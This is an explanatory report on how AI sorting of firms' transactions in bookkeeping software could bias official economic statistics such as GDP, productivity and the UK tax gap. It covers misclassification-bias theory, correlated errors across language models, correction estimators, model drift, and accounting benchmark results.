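# How AI-processed business records could affect the reliability of official economic statistics

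## From a firm's books to official statistics

Official economic statistics are figures that government bodies publish on matters such as a country's output, productivity and tax. Agencies compile many of them from the records of sales, purchases and wages that firms keep for their own purposes, with each item filed under a heading in the firm's books. An owner, clerk or accountant used to choose the heading, but software increasingly does so through AI categorisation, in which machine learning or a language model assigns a transaction or record to a category. If the software's choices differ systematically from the ones people used to make, the published figures could become better or worse even if the agency hasn't changed its methods.

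### The path of one purchase

Suppose a self-employed designer in Britain has one assistant, sells £100,000 of design work a year and pays £100 a month for design software. Each month a bank feed, an automatic link between the bank and the bookkeeping software, delivers the payment's date, its amount and a short text naming the payee. A person or a program then assigns the payment to a category in the chart of accounts, the firm's list of categories for its transactions. "Software subscriptions" would be right, and "office costs" would be adequate for most purposes. "Computer equipment" would record a running cost as an asset, and "private spending by the owner" would leave the payment out of the business's costs.

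The £1,200 a year can reach the government by several routes, some more detailed than others. One is the income tax return. Since April 2026, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has required people with more than £50,000 of gross income from self-employment and property to keep digital records in compatible software (*Understanding Making Tax Digital for Income Tax*). The threshold falls to £30,000 in April 2027 and £20,000 in April 2028. Each record needs an amount, a date and a category (*Keep digital records*). Every quarter the software totals the records by category and sends HMRC the totals, but not the individual records (*Send quarterly updates*).

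HMRC's *Making Tax Digital for Income Tax* (2026) lists thirteen expense categories for a trader, and none of them is software. A designer's software subscription could go under "Phone, fax, stationery and other office costs" or under "Other business expenses". The designer may note what the money was for, but HMRC does not require that in the quarterly update, according to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Record keeping and quarterly updates*. These categories exist to work out tax. The European Commission's guidance on national accounts warns that categories in such sources may differ from the statistical ones, or that people may apply them differently.

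The value added tax (VAT) return is much less detailed. Of its nine boxes, box 6 holds total sales and box 7 total purchases, so the subscription counts the same in box 7 whether the books call it office costs or training. How the software sorts a transaction affects these totals only in marginal cases, for instance if it treats a business purchase as private or a loan as a sale. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, uses the sales totals to supplement its monthly business surveys, which feed into the output measure of GDP, as ONS explains in its quality report on the data. ONS first included VAT data for the last quarter of 2025 in its national accounts for the first quarter of 2026, and revised its figures.

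ONS collects more detail through surveys. Each year it sends a compulsory form, the Annual Purchases Survey, to about 33,000 businesses. They must report what they bought, excluding capital investment, broken down by product. The designer could reasonably enter the subscription under software publishing, computer programming and consultancy, or data processing and web hosting. ONS uses the answers to build the supply and use tables, which match what each industry produces with who buys it, and uses those tables to set the annual level of GDP in current prices. Because the survey is a sample, a small firm's answer also represents those of many similar firms.

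Australia has the shortest link between books and statistics. Small firms there can connect their Xero, MYOB or QuickBooks accounting software to a web application when they fill in a survey for the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS 2025). The application lists the firm's accounts beside each question, the respondent selects the relevant ones, and the application adds them up. Only the totals go to the ABS. The application reuses the selection to pre-fill the next quarter's form. The ABS calls the survey's data essential for calculating GDP.

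### The quantities at stake

The designer's tax return is administrative data, meaning data that an organization collects to run a service, here the tax system, and that statisticians reuse. The survey answer is not administrative data, but it comes from the same books as the tax return, so a sorting error in the books can end up in both.

In the national accounts, the designer's output is the £100,000 of design work. Intermediate consumption is what the business buys and uses up to produce it, say £40,000 including the subscription. Capital formation is spending on assets used in production for more than a year, such as a new computer. Value added is output minus intermediate consumption, here £60,000. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of all producers' value added, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. Labour productivity is value added per job or per hour worked, which is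 £30,000 per job if two people work in the business.

If the software records the subscription as equipment and the agency uses the firm's figures unadjusted, intermediate consumption falls by £1,200 and value added rises by the same amount. Productivity rises by £600 per job, even though the studio's work has not changed.

The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and firms should in theory pay and what they do pay. If the designer uses half of the subscription for a private hobby but deducts all of it, the unpaid tax on the wrongly deducted £600 is part of the gap. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) provisionally estimates the gap for 2024–25 at £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of the tax due in theory.

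A series break is a jump or bend in a published series caused by a change in how it is measured. If an update to a popular bookkeeping product moved subscriptions from "office costs" to "equipment", investment by small firms could appear to jump even if they had not invested more.

### Where AI can do the sorting

AI can enter this path in the firm's bookkeeping software, in the preparation of a return or survey answer, or inside the agency.

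Bookkeeping is the obvious place for AI to enter a firm's records. Yapily's *Accounting automation in the age of AI*, a vendor's guide, lists transaction categorisation and coding among the most common tasks for automation tools. The model suggests a ledger account for each bank transaction, and the user accepts it, changes it or never checks it.

AI can help prepare a return by mapping the firm's accounts onto official categories or suggesting how to treat a doubtful item. HMRC expects this to happen. In its *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, published in January 2026, it tells developers to be open about a model's limitations, build in human oversight and remind users that they remain responsible for an accurate return. The Australian survey application has a similar step, in which the respondent, rather than AI, matches accounts to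 questions. The application saves the selection, so one wrong match could repeat every quarter if nobody reviews it.

Agencies also use AI themselves. In a post for the Association of Public Data Users, Johnson and Williams (2026) describe how the Statistics of Income division of the IRS, the US tax authority, trained a model on data that staff had already corrected. The division used the model to improve the industry codes that taxpayers write on their returns.

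An agency can check its own model's output against the original data, but it cannot do this for a firm's model. Its staff have both the taxpayer's original entry and the code the model assigned, so they can code a sample by hand and compare. In its catalogue of errors in administrative data, ONS recommends a similar approach to processing errors generally, which is to audit the processing stage, for example by comparing the raw data with the entered data. But the raw data for the designer's subscription is the bank line, which stays in the bookkeeping software. HMRC receives a total that already combines the subscription with the phone bill.

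ONS receives the monthly VAT figures uncleaned and cannot contact a business to confirm a return, although it can do so for its own surveys. It relies on automatic rules instead. One rule corrects returns that appear to have been reported in thousands of pounds by mistake. If turnover falls to about a thousandth of the previous figure, the system multiplies it by 1,000. Another flags firms that report the same figure quarter after quarter. The checks on the Annual Purchases Survey flag forms whose parts do not add up to the total, or whose figures have moved by more than a set percentage since the year before. Rules like these are good at catching one firm's large mistake, but they would miss a £1,200 subscription entered on the wrong line, because the total stays the same and the firm's figures hardly change. They would miss it even if ten thousand firms made the same mistake.

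The tax authority does not supervise the sorting directly either. Almost 90% of digital tax returns now arrive through third-party software, from nearly 3,000 providers, according to HMRC's *Strategic approach to third party software* (2026). HMRC is concentrating on the components that connect to its own systems and does not seek to direct how providers build the rest. It plans to set accuracy standards for connected products and analyse error patterns across them. The analysis might in time reveal a product whose users' figures all shift together. HMRC has not yet settled what guardrails AI features need, but it intends to explore the question. Its detailed delivery plan is due by spring 2027.

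The old way of sorting had weaknesses too. HMRC also could not see inside the designer's books when the designer did them. *Setting standards for tax software* (Dodwell, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) names the bookkeeping competence of the people who enter the data as a key risk for tax compliance, and warns that good software design cannot replace training. A model that sorts better than an untrained owner would improve the records where officials cannot see the sorting. With AI, the greater worry is shared errors. A thousand owners make many different mistakes, some of which offset each other, whereas a thousand users of one model may all make the same one.

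### Level, change and split

Sorting errors can do three kinds of damage to a published figure, and a figure can suffer one without the others.

A consistent error in business records distorts the level of a statistic but has little effect on its growth rate. Black (2025), in *Aggregate productivity VAT*, estimated value added for most of the UK's market industries from 194 million VAT returns and compared the results with the Annual Business Survey, for which ONS questions about 50,000 firms a year. The VAT-based figure was about 10% too low because recorded purchases were too high. Firms have an incentive to overstate purchases, since they reclaim the tax on them. The growth rates were similar, however. Value added rose by 44.0% on the VAT data and 45.3% on the survey between 2011 and 2019, and by 25.6% and 23.9% between 2019 and 2023. Black's comparison did not involve AI, but the same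 logic applies to an AI model that makes a consistent error.

For single firms the agreement was far worse. In about a third of some 230,000 yearly comparisons, the two sources' growth rates for the same firm differed by more than half of their average. The differences were spread almost evenly in both directions, which helps to explain how the totals could still track each other. Wide disagreement about individual firms therefore does not prove that a total is wrong, but errors that fell mostly in one direction would bias it.

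A statistic can show a false change over time when its measurement error changes, even if measurement has improved. HMRC's estimate of the Corporation Tax gap jumped between 2018–19 and 2019–20, which HMRC attributes partly to better data collection. It now suspects that it understated the small-business part of the gap in the earlier years, and warns that the two periods may not be comparable. Compliance may therefore have worsened less sharply than the series shows. AI that made small firms' records more accurate could similarly create a false rise or fall in official statistics.

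Statistical agencies can adjust for a break in their data when they know about it in advance. When ONS brought a new survey of goods and services into the national accounts, it extended the results back from 2016 to 2007 "to avoid a discontinuity in the GDP data". It could do this because it had chosen the new source and knew which years the data covered. AI categorisation spreads firm by firm and changes with each software update, so agencies have no specific date at which to look for a break.

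A total can also be right while its split between industries or groups of taxpayers is wrong. If the designer's subscription is reported on the survey form as computer consultancy instead of software publishing, intermediate consumption does not change, but the tables attribute the sale to the wrong kind of supplier. Often the total and the split change together. ONS (2026) reports that a new survey source recently raised the estimated size of the UK economy and increased the share of services in 2024 from 80.4% to 81.2%. Corrections can also distort the split. ONS learns from survey returns that some firms have the wrong industry code, but it can then correct only the firms in the sample. It cautions that this can bias the estimates when firms move systematically from one industry to another.

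Business size is the most important breakdown for the tax gap, because small businesses account for 62% of it. If they adopt AI bookkeeping faster or slower than large companies, their measured share could change even if everyone pays tax as honestly and carefully as before.

### The state of direct evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the effect of AI bookkeeping on an official statistical series. Nobody has shown whether it has changed estimates of GDP, productivity or a tax gap.

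The closest research addresses other questions. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, examine how well the national accounts capture the AI that firms buy, build and use. They find, among other gaps, that existing surveys group purchases of AI services with other software, and they want agencies to collect administrative or transaction data to separate the two. That remedy would depend on how firms' software labels the transactions. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) traces how spending on AI appears in the components of US GDP. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) argues that quality now depends on the entire information chain, but it focuses on chatbots that relay published figures to readers and does not discuss firms' ledgers.

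A direct test would sort the same firms' transactions once with AI and once without, then calculate the published total from each version. It would require cooperation between the software companies, which hold the transactions, and the statistical agencies, which compile the totals.

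## Theory: how sorting errors change published totals

Until someone runs such a test, statistical theory is the best guide to what the results might be. Statisticians worked out most of this theory for classifiers that their own agencies train and run, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers in firms' bookkeeping software.

### From single errors to a wrong total

Suppose a group of firms sorts every purchase into one of two categories, capital (equipment and other assets) or running costs. Three numbers determine how much capital their books show:

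- a, the true share of purchases that are capital
- p11, the chance that a capital purchase ends up under capital
- p00, the chance that a running cost ends up under running costs

Recorded capital consists of the capital purchases that the books get right, a·p11, plus the running costs that end up under capital by mistake, (1 − a)·(1 − p00). The expected measured share is therefore:

a·p11 + (1 − a)·(1 − p00)

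*Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) starts from this formula. The measured share is right only if the running costs wrongly counted as capital equal the capital purchases not counted as capital. Misclassification bias is the error that results when the two amounts differ.

A confusion matrix counts items by their true category and the category they received. With two categories, it has four cells. The table lists these cells for three ways of sorting the same 1,000 purchases, 100 of which are capital. The recognition rates are invented, and the next section covers measured ones.

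| Sorted by | Capital under capital | Capital under running costs | Running costs under capital | Running costs under running costs | Accuracy | Measured capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers (p11 = 0.80, p00 = 0.978) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 96.0% | 10.0% |
| AI (p11 = 0.90, p00 = 0.98) | 90 | 10 | 18 | 882 | 97.2% | 10.8% |
| AI after an update (p11 = 0.90, p00 = 0.99) | 90 | 10 | 9 | 891 | 98.1% | 9.9% |

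The bookkeepers make 40 mistakes, 20 in each direction, so the mistakes cancel out and the total is right. The AI makes only 28, but they don't fully cancel out, because it misses 10 capital purchases and files 18 running costs as capital. If all the firms switched to AI at once, measured capital would rise by 8% with no change in what anyone bought. The update would then lower it by about the same amount, even though accuracy improves at both steps.

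Firms would not all switch at once. If half of them used the AI, the measured share would be 10.4%. Spread over several years, the change would look more like a modest investment boom than a series break.

Rare categories are especially prone to this. Running costs outnumber capital purchases by nine to one here, so misfiling 1% of running costs as capital adds as much to measured capital as missing 9% of capital purchases removes. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with much more accurate software. Of 100,000 companies, 10,000 are webshops. A classifier misses 1% of the webshops and wrongly labels 0.5% of the other companies as webshops. It classifies more than 99% of companies correctly but counts 10,350 webshops, 3.5% too many.

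Greater accuracy does not always mean less bias, either. In *Misclassification Bias in Statistical Learning* (2021), Meertens plots accuracy and bias for every combination of the two recognition rates, with a true share of 30%, and finds regions where raising accuracy increases the bias. The bookkeepers' rates in the table happen to be close to the line of zero bias, and switching to the AI moves the rates away from it. If the bookkeepers' rates had been far from that line, the same AI could have improved the total.

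A larger dataset does not reduce the bias either. Kloos and colleagues point out that people sometimes mistake the low random variation of a large count for accuracy. With a million purchases, chance would typically move the AI's measured share by less than 0.02 percentage points, but the bias would still be 0.8 points.

If the true share rises by one point and the recognition rates stay the same, the measured share rises by p11 + p00 − 1 points, which is 0.78 points for the bookkeepers and 0.88 for the AI. Once every firm used the same stable AI, the series would therefore follow real changes in investment more closely than before, even though its level would be further off. Measured changes would be less reliable while firms were switching to the AI and whenever the software changed.

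### Errors weighted by money and by group

Official totals are sums of money, so a mistake affects them in proportion to the amount involved. Suppose the 100 capital purchases are 90 laptops at £500 each and 10 machines at £20,000 each, worth £245,000 together. Software that misses 10 of these purchases has a recognition rate of 90% by count, but it loses 2% of the value if all 10 are laptops and 82% if they are the machines.

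The same formula applies to amounts of money if the chance of a mistake does not depend on the amount. Meertens and colleagues, whose test data were company tax returns, assume this to keep the algebra simple. They add that error rates may well vary with the amount in practice, in which case a statistician can group items of similar size and treat each group separately. Their version of the formula also covers more than two categories. For the thirteen expense categories on the British tax return, it would need 156 error rates, one for each way an expense could be put in the wrong category.

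Software may also make more mistakes for one group of firms than for another, which would distort comparisons between them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which an annotator reads 10,000 patient records and notes which patients had a bad reaction. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on their scale. An annotator who was wrong at random 15% of the time produced an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators who were each right about 94% of the time, but whose misses fell mainly on one group of patients, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. An agency that compares investment in construction with investment in retail faces a similar problem if its software identifies one trade's suppliers more accurately than the other's.

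This happens with real classifiers too. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) examined Perspective, a widely used tool that detects toxic comments online. It matched human judgements 92% of the time, but it more often mislabelled comments as toxic when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. These errors produced a relationship between toxicity and "likes" that disappeared when the researchers used the human labels.

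### Errors that firms share

The analysis so far uses the same recognition rates for every firm. In reality, some firms' books overstate capital and others understate it, so the errors partly cancel in a national total. How much they cancel depends on whether the errors are related across firms.

Let s be the standard deviation of one firm's error, which is a measure of how far such errors typically stray from their mean, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two firms. The average error over N firms then has a standard deviation of:

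s·√((1 − r)/N + r)

Each firm's error can be modeled as the sum of a part that all firms share and a part of its own, with r as the shared part's portion of the variance. Averaging shrinks the firms' own parts but not the shared part. If s is the standard deviation of one firm's error, the average error across 10,000 firms with unrelated errors (r = 0) has a standard deviation of 0.01s, so the errors nearly cancel. If r is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.22s, or 22 times as large. That is about the same as for 20 firms with unrelated errors, and adding another 10,000 firms makes almost no difference.

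Bookkeeping software can easily create a shared part of the error. If a model mistakes a cloud provider's monthly bill for an equipment purchase, it will probably do so for every customer of that provider. But r was not zero when people sorted the records either. Business owners read the same official guidance and share the incentive to overstate purchases, which affected Black's VAT figures. These habits probably change slowly, whereas a software company can change its model for all its customers in a day.

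An advantage of shared errors is that someone can find and fix them in one place. Correcting how the model classifies the cloud provider's bill fixes the error for every firm that uses the model.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that a whole research field could similarly inherit the bias of one standard tool. Competition between vendors would reduce the problem if their models made different mistakes, and several studies have tested whether language models do.

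The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are more likely to be the same. Models with different brand names may also still behave alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

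In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied how nine models from seven families sorted pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the logic of the formula above, nine such models carry about as much information as two independent ones. People did better, with ten human labels worth between four and six independent ones. The models' shared mistakes also tended in one direction. When all nine were wrong, half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", a category that applied to only a sixth of the items. This tendency matters more for a published total than the correlation does, because shared mistakes in different directions could still cancel out.

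Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine vendors on two sets of questions and found average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38. Models from the same vendor were only slightly more alike than models from different vendors. In a wider group of 67 models, all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate that the correlations between pairs would predict, though that figure is based on only 17 problems. Errors were more strongly correlated in forecasting, where they have a size and a direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three vendors' models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

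None of these numbers can be used as the value of r. The researchers gave every model the same questions, whereas two firms make different purchases, and their errors are related only to the extent that they buy similar things. The studies also didn't use business transactions. But they suggest that spreading firms across several vendors might help little. Suppose five vendors divide the market equally and each vendor's model has its own bias, with standard deviation s. If the biases were unrelated, the standard deviation of the market's average bias would be 0.45s. With a correlation of 0.4, it would be 0.72s, and adding more vendors could not bring it below 0.63s. HMRC's list of nearly 3,000 software providers is therefore not very reassuring, particularly if many of them build on the same few language models.

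Yet models can still differ often when the correlation is 0.4. Yang and Wang found that even leading models with similar test scores gave different answers to 16% to 38% of questions. They also had eight models mark children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The marks from all eight indicated that the programme worked, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the original human marks. A firm's figures may therefore change when it switches bookkeeping products, or when its vendor replaces the underlying language model, even if the old and new models are equally accurate on average. In a market with a few similar vendors, published totals could contain a shared bias that does not average out, as well as smaller jumps when many customers switch.

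### Correcting a biased total

If statisticians know how often a classifier errs, they can correct the total without correcting individual records. They need a checked sample, in which experts have established the true category of each item. There are two common ways to use this sample.

The misclassification estimator runs the bias formula backwards. It takes p11 and p00 from the checked sample and solves for the true share:

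(measured share + p00 − 1) / (p00 + p11 − 1)

For the AI in the example, before its update, this gives (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, which is 10%.

The calibration estimator starts from the labels instead. Of the 108 purchases the AI labels as capital, 90 (83.3%) really are capital. Of the 892 it labels as running costs, 10 (1.1%) are really capital. Multiplying each percentage by the share of purchases with that label and adding the results also gives 10%.

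Kloos and colleagues compared the misclassification and calibration estimators when the checked sample is drawn at random from the purchases the statistic covers. In that case, the calibration estimator is unbiased and has the smaller expected error, at least for samples of reasonable size. In one of their simulations, the category of interest made up 98% of the items and the recognition rates were 0.94 and 0.97. With a checked sample of 1,000, the typical error fell from 2.8 percentage points without correction to 0.6 with the misclassification estimator and 0.36 with the calibration estimator. Using the share in the checked sample alone, without the classifier, would have given an error of 0.44 points, so most of the improvement came from the checking.

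The misclassification estimator performs poorly with weak classifiers and small samples because it divides by p00 + p11 − 1, which is close to zero when the classifier is little better than guessing. Meertens and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme case in which it gave an estimate of −75 webshops among 100 companies. They propose a method that rules out such impossible values.

Any correction also adds uncertainty. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies a correction to AI labels for 29,238 items from city council meetings and estimates the share of members of the public at between 31.3% and 35.5%. That range is about four times as wide as it would be if every label were correct. The human labels used as the truth also contained mistakes. Bookkeeping has the same problem, since two accountants may disagree about whether a purchase is an asset.

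For firms' books, the bigger obstacle is that the agency lacks the transactions it would need to draw a checked sample. The software company might not have to hand them over, though. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026), a paper on economists' use of such labels, notes that its corrections require only the two error rates and the size of the sample used to estimate them. A software company could report those three numbers for each version of its product without revealing any customer's purchases.

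### Drift and software updates

The comparison by Kloos and colleagues assumes that the checked sample and the statistic cover the same period. Agencies publish every month or quarter, and checking a new sample by hand each time is expensive, so they would be tempted to reuse an old one. This makes drift a problem, meaning a change over time in what is being classified or in how it relates to the data the classifier uses.

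In *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020) studied the mildest form, called prior probability shift, in which the true share changes but the classifier recognises members of each category as well as before. The next table shows the results of both estimators for the AI in the example, always using the sample from the first period. It also includes the update that raises p00 to 0.99, which is not a prior probability shift.

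| Situation | True share | Uncorrected | Misclassification estimator | Calibration estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the checked sample | 10.0% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Firms buy more capital | 12.0% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| The vendor updates the model | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

When firms buy more capital, the misclassification estimator still works, but the calibration estimator misses 28% of the rise. It counts 83.3% of the purchases labelled capital as actual capital purchases. That percentage was correct when capital purchases made up 10% of the total, but it has risen to 86% now that they are more common. Using the old percentage pulls the estimate back towards the old share. The uncorrected series misses only 12% of the rise in this example, so the calibration estimator makes the estimate of the change less accurate even though it improves the estimate of the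 level.

Meertens and colleagues prove that if neither recognition rate is higher than p, the calibration estimator misses at least 4p(1 − p) of any true change, which is 36% when p is 0.9. The loss is larger for rare categories, reaching 61% when the true share is 10% and both rates are 0.9. A larger checked sample does not reduce the loss, because it still describes the wrong period. They therefore advise against using the calibration estimator for time series unless the agency has new checked data in each period. They find it preferable only when the classifier is poor or the true share has hardly changed.

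The misclassification estimator performs well only if two assumptions hold. The first is that an item's true category determines the data the classifier uses, as a disease causes symptoms. The second is that this relationship stays the same from one period to the next. Much of bookkeeping fits the first assumption reasonably well. For example, a van dealer's name appears on the bank line because the firm bought a van. The assumption fits less well where a rule uses the data to determine the category, such as when a firm treats a laptop as an asset only above a certain price.

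*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) shows that wrongly treating the recognition rates as stable exaggerates changes, while wrongly treating the calibration percentages as stable understates them. Both errors are smaller with a more accurate classifier, which is a point in favour of better AI.

The second assumption can fail even if the software doesn't change. For example, new suppliers may appear whose names were not in the model's training data, or firms may start to rent equipment they used to buy. And p11 and p00 describe the software and its user together, so they change if owners trust the software more and stop checking its suggestions.

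A vendor's update breaks both estimators more directly. Wu and Resnick's argument for stable recognition rates holds only if the classifier stays the same. In the table's last row, the vendor has improved its product so much that the uncorrected figure is almost right, at 9.9%. An agency that did not know about the update would go on subtracting a bias that no longer existed and publish 9.0% or 9.3%. To avoid this, it would need to know each version's error rates and the share of the economy using each version at any given time.

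Even current error rates for the whole market might not be enough to compare industries. The standard correction assumes that the classifier errs equally often in every group, as *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out. An agency would have to check enough purchases in each industry to test that assumption. A new random sample each period, which random tax audits might supply, would remove the need to assume that old error rates still hold.

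## Tests and field studies of AI bookkeeping

The recognition rates in the worked example are hypothetical, and real ones are scarce. Most published tests of AI bookkeeping report only overall accuracy, meaning how often the software chose the category that accountants considered right. As the webshop example showed, accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether a total is biased. But it indicates roughly how many records could end up in a different category once AI sorts them, and some tests also show what kinds of mistakes the software makes.

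### Sorting transactions

Much of the evidence comes from Digits, an American company that sells AI accounting software. In *Beyond the AI Hype* (2026), Hapke, Pu and colleagues gave 19 general-purpose language models 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses to classify. Each transaction came with its description, the amount, the account on the other side of the entry and the firm's own chart of accounts. Accountants had reviewed the answers used for scoring. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.1%, while Digits' own system scored 93.5%.

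For a human comparison, Digits paid 12 people, some experienced accountants and some final-year accounting students, to sort 2,000 of the transactions. They were split into four groups of three, and each member of a group independently sorted the same 500 transactions from one business. Overall, the participants chose the approved category 79.1% of the time. For 10.4% of the transactions, the three group members chose three different categories.

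Later in 2026, Digits tested 13 models on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Five models beat the human baseline, according to the company's *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. The best scored 81%, or 87% with tools and more information about the business.

| Sorter | All 17,792 transactions | 2,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model, January 2026 | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| Best general model, later in 2026 | not reported | 81% |
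| The same, with tools and business context | not reported | 87% |
| Outsourced accountants | not tested | 79.1% |
| Digits' own system | 93.5% | 97.8% |

The two columns are not comparable because the 2,000 transactions were easier for the models, so the difference between 72% and 81% overstates how much general models improved within the year. If both rounds used the same 2,000 transactions, the best score rose by about two points. Progress on the full set was also gradual, from about 66% in the March 2025 edition (Hapke, Howard and colleagues, 2025) to 72%. PYMNTS's *Digits Adds AI Agents to Accounting Platform* had already reported the 97.8%, along with the 79.1% for accountants, from an earlier press release.

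The vendor Digits ran these tests on its own customers' transactions, and its own product did best. Hapke and colleagues do not explain who or what first assigned the categories. If the reviewing accountants started from categories that Digits' software had suggested, the software's score would partly measure agreement with its own earlier output.

The human baseline is also weaker than it sounds, because the 12 accountants knew nothing about the business beyond what the models were given and spent about 34 seconds on each transaction. A firm's regular bookkeeper would know whether a payment to a hardware shop was for a client's kitchen or for the office. Hapke and colleagues attribute the limit on general models' accuracy to the same lack of background, since the models had no record of how a firm had treated similar purchases before. Commercial software usually has that record, which makes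 it more accurate. This should also make the switch to AI less visible in official statistics, because software that learns a firm's habits continues them, including bad ones such as filing tools under materials.

Many of the mistakes in these tests would not matter to a statistician. The firms had an average of 92 categories each, and some split travel costs by department. The benchmark counts a flight recorded under the wrong department as an error, but both departments' travel belongs on the same line of a British tax return. If categories that share a line were merged, the error rate could be far below 20%. Digits has not published that rate or how often models confuse equipment with running costs.

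Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) describe a smaller test on British invoices in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*. Two of them work at the University of Bristol and the third at a company, System Holdings. They used 2,423 invoices from seven clients of an accountancy firm, each labelled by hand by professional accountants. A very small language model trained on the invoices reached 96% accuracy. The task was easier than the one Digits set, because there were only twelve categories and the model could use the full text of an invoice instead of a line from a bank statement.

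The researchers also tried a method without AI, which looks up the supplier and assigns the category that supplier's invoices most often had. This rule beat a general-purpose language model that had no training on the invoices, because firms tend to buy the same things from the same suppliers. Its performance fell sharply for clients whose invoices were not in its data. The researchers' trained model did better with these clients, but it needed about 100 invoices from a new client to score 0.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed items and false ones.

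Errors of this kind would be least common in the books of established firms with regular suppliers and most common in those of start-ups and firms that change what they buy. Growth statistics depend heavily on these newer and changing firms.

Ceccherini and colleagues also plotted how the model represented the invoices before training. Ordinary purchases overlapped with the directors' loan account, which records what a company and its directors owe each other, including private shopping that a director paid for with the company's money. The overlap makes sense, since a supermarket receipt looks much the same whether the food is for a café's customers or the owner's family. If software files private shopping as a business purchase, the company's recorded costs are too high and its taxable profit too low. The reverse mistake makes recorded profit too high, and the overlap alone does not show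 which mistake is more common.

The 96% figure excludes the 30 rarest categories, which held about a tenth of the invoices, because they contained too few examples. Misclassification also distorts the totals of rare categories most easily. The result is still encouraging for tax. Ceccherini and colleagues point out that HMRC attributes roughly half of the UK tax gap to errors and lack of care, some of which better sorting could prevent.

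### Closing the books

Besides sorting transactions, a bookkeeper closes the books at the end of each month, which means checking them against bank statements and other documents and assigning income and costs to the right month. For example, a firm that uses electricity in March but receives the bill in April should record the cost in March. Accountants call this entry an accrual.

An early test of AI bookkeeping was AccountingBench, which the AI research group Penrose Labs published in 2025. Language models kept a real software company's books for a year, and Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the findings. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year, the models' balances differed from the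 accountant's by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Errors can build up like this because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Suppose a firm repays £1,000 of a loan every month and the software records the repayments as running costs. In January, costs and debt are both £1,000 too high. If nobody corrects the error, both are £12,000 too high by December. A careful bookkeeper would compare the recorded debt with the lender's statement in February and correct it. The models in AccountingBench sometimes recorded transactions before they had worked out what the source data meant, struggled to correct the mistakes and eventually stopped trying, which led to more mistakes.

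Some errors cancel out over the year. If the software charges a full year's insurance to January, costs are too high that month and too low in the next eleven, but the annual total is right. Mistakes like this would distort monthly and quarterly statistics more than annual ones.

Models have improved a great deal since then. DualEntry, another vendor of accounting software, gives them 101 tasks with a fixed chart of accounts and marks each answer right or wrong. The best of 19 models scored 77.3% in a round covered by Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. By August 2026, the best of 42 models, xAI's Grok 4.5, scored 84.2%, according to Abaza's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026).

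The overall score obscures large differences between tasks. In an earlier round, models scored above 90% on transaction classification and journal entries but much lower on the month-end close, according to ERP News. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) lists only 13 questions on classification and 12 on the month-end close, so a single answer changes either score by about eight percentage points.

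In July 2026, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reported a more demanding test. It used ten fictional companies, each with its accounting system, spreadsheets and documents as they stood at the end of a month. Mercor, which builds AI tests, and Ramp, which sells finance software, ran the project jointly. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks and marking criteria for each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of nine models, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Its lowest score was 51.0%, on accruals and similar schedules.

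Every model attempted every task eight times. Fable 5 got 20.1% of the tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. These scores probably understate how well AI handles everyday bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since.

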